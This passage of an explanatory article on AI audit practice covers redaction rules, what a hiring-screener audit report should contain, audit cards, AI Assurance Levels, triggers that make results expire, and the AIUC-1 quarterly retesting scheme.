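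| The regulator | Everything, including the test cases and the auditor's working papers | Nothing |

The employer shouldn't receive the current test cases, even though it pays for the audit. Researchers need terms that allow the employer to protect applicants' privacy but not to veto findings.

Redaction is where this arrangement is easiest to abuse. Illinois and California's SB 813 already require some justification for redactions, but a standard could be stricter in four ways:

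1. Nobody may redact the conclusion, the counts behind it or the list of tests not done.
2. The report numbers each redaction and gives its ground, such as "unfixed security flaw", and the date when the ground will lapse.
3. The auditor states whether the redactions change what a reader would conclude. METR did something close to this after its investigation at OpenAI.
4. The regulator always holds the unredacted copy and can order publication.

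Publishing results for a very small group could identify its members, for example if only three people from that group applied for a job. The auditor could combine that job with similar ones or add another year's data, and should say so in the report.

### What the public report should contain

In the follow-up to Gender Shades, IBM's software misclassified 16.97% of darker-skinned women. IBM's own test, on a replica of the same benchmark, gave 3.46%. The main difference was that IBM counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%. Both numbers could be correct, but a reader who saw only the percentages could not reconcile them.

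A usable report therefore has to describe the test as well as the result. The entries below use the version of the screener example in which 20 applicants gave no group. The other details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and setting | Version 4.2, with the employer's instructions of March 3 and a cut-off score of 70, for sales jobs |
| Scope and exclusions | All 520 applications from January to December. Excludes recruiters' later decisions, age and disability |
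| Auditor and fees | Names of the firm and team members, and who did what. The employer chose the firm and paid $60,000. No other income from the employer or vendor in three years |
| Access | Full logs and instructions; black-box access to the model |
| Main result | Group A: 120 of 400 selected. Group B: 22 of 100. Ratio 0.73, 95% interval 0.49 to 1.09 |
| Missing data | Group unknown for 20 people, six of them selected. The ratio could be from 0.62 to 0.91 |
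| Conclusion | "Not determined" against the employer's limit of 0.8 |
| Failures | The screener rejected 19 of 20 test résumés with a two-year career gap. The auditor planned a test of recruiters but did not run it |
| Limits on use | Doesn't support claims about other jobs, other employers or later versions |
| Response | The employer will remove the penalty for career gaps by June 1. The vendor disputes the finding, and its reasons are attached |
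| Expiry | December 31, or earlier if a listed change occurs |

An audit report should state its conclusion at the top of the page. For *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who write, use or study AI evaluation reports, and heard that policymakers tend not to read the reports in detail.

An audit card is a checklist for reporting the context of an evaluation. It covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the integrity of the process was protected, and who reviewed it. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The checklist includes useful items missing from the screener's report, notably an outside review of the methods and a way for readers to submit corrections.

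But a card leaves the details of "how" to the literature on each type of evaluation. An auditor of the screener could complete a card without giving a confidence interval or the number of applicants in each group, so a standard for hiring audits needs to require both.

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to early 2025, some by outside testers and many by the developers. They gave each item 0, 1 or 2, and the average was 1.25 for describing what was evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the integrity of the process.

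Only three of the 20 reports covered how the organisation chose its auditors, conflicts of interest or contract terms, and those three mostly described people hired for comparison tests. Seven reports described access or resources. None explained what would make its results obsolete. Four Google DeepMind documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so even a single company had no settled practice.

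These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report that disclosed the lack of outside review, and explained it, would get full marks for that item. The reports are also old by the standards of the field. Still, the scores suggest that evaluators leave out the least flattering context unless someone requires it. Of the 21 laws, policies and other frameworks the team examined, only eight required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only two about access.

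### Four levels of assurance for frontier developers

For audits of the largest developers, Brundage and colleagues also propose that the report state one of four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs). The higher the level, the less the auditor relies on what the company provides. At the lower levels, the auditor can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system, while audits at the higher levels cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally.

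The January 2026 paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. Its near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art is AAL-2, which involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible when the paper appeared.

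An auditor might have reasonable assurance that a developer's test logs match its safety framework while trusting that the logs are genuine. Stating the AAL alongside the accountants' term would show readers how much the conclusion depends on that trust. Illinois, which does not require any particular level of assurance, could adopt both labels without changing who performs the audits.

A developer can also easily advertise that it was "audited to AAL-2", but the level only describes how deeply the auditor looked. An AAL-2 audit could be full of bad findings, so the report should always print the conclusion beside the level.

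### When a result expires

Audit results for version 4.2 of a system may not hold for later versions. The vendor may replace the underlying language model a week after the audit, which may change the direction of any racial bias. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

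Staufer and colleagues give substantial retraining, changed components and a new context of use as examples of events that could make an audit result no longer valid. For the screener, a standard could list such events and specify how much new audit work each one requires.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What the auditor repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retrains the model | Everything about the screener's behaviour | All tests of the screener |
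| The employer edits the instructions or moves the cut-off score | Impact ratios and paired tests | Both, using stored applications |
| The employer uses the screener for a new kind of job | Impact ratios and qualification tests | Both, for that job |
| A different mix of people starts to apply | Impact ratios | The ratios, using new applications |
| A credible complaint contradicts a finding | That finding | The relevant test |

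Vendors will want an exception for small updates, and they should have one, since a full audit after every bug fix would be far too expensive. But "small" is hard to define, because an update that changes few decisions can still change the impact ratio a lot. Suppose an update changes 1% of the screener's decisions, or five of the original 500. If all five are people from group B whom the screener used to select and now rejects, the number selected from group B drops from 22 to 17, and the impact ratio drops from 0.73 to 0.57.

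A better test for an update is to run the stored applications through both the new version and the one the auditor examined, then recalculate the ratios. If each update were compared only with the previous version, a vendor could make ten small changes and end up with a different product under the old certificate.

Waiting for new applicants is a much weaker check. At the same selection rates, a quarter of a year's applicants (100 from group A and 25 from group B) would give an interval of about 0.33 to 1.63. An auditor could easily mistake chance variation for a change in the software, or miss a real change.

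#### Quarterly retesting by AIUC

A commercial scheme already sets a schedule for retesting. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with certification under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026).

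Schellman says that it collects the audit evidence and writes detailed reports, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the AIUC-1 certificate. AIUC's tests put an agent through thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents. AIUC-1 requires new tests every quarter, while New York requires a bias audit once a year.

Both companies sell the service, and most of the claims for it come from them, including from Schellman's chief executive, Desai. AIUC also accredits the auditors who work under AIUC-1 and sells insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays when an agent fails has a reason to test it properly, but if it also earns money from certificates, it has a reason to keep the customers who buy them. Two contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for AIUC.

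Triggers are still needed with quarterly tests, because if a vendor replaces its model the day after a test, customers could rely on an outdated result for about three months. The accounting half of the scheme is also changing. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) reports that the AICPA has proposed new criteria for SOC 2 and is taking comments until January 15, 2027. A certificate should therefore name the edition of the criteria it is based on.

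The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lets companies that hold an AIUC-1 certificate add a "trustmark" to their entries in its public registry. Buyers would learn more if each entry also listed the version tested, the date of the last test and any failures, and if the registry suspended the mark whenever a vendor changed the model between tests.
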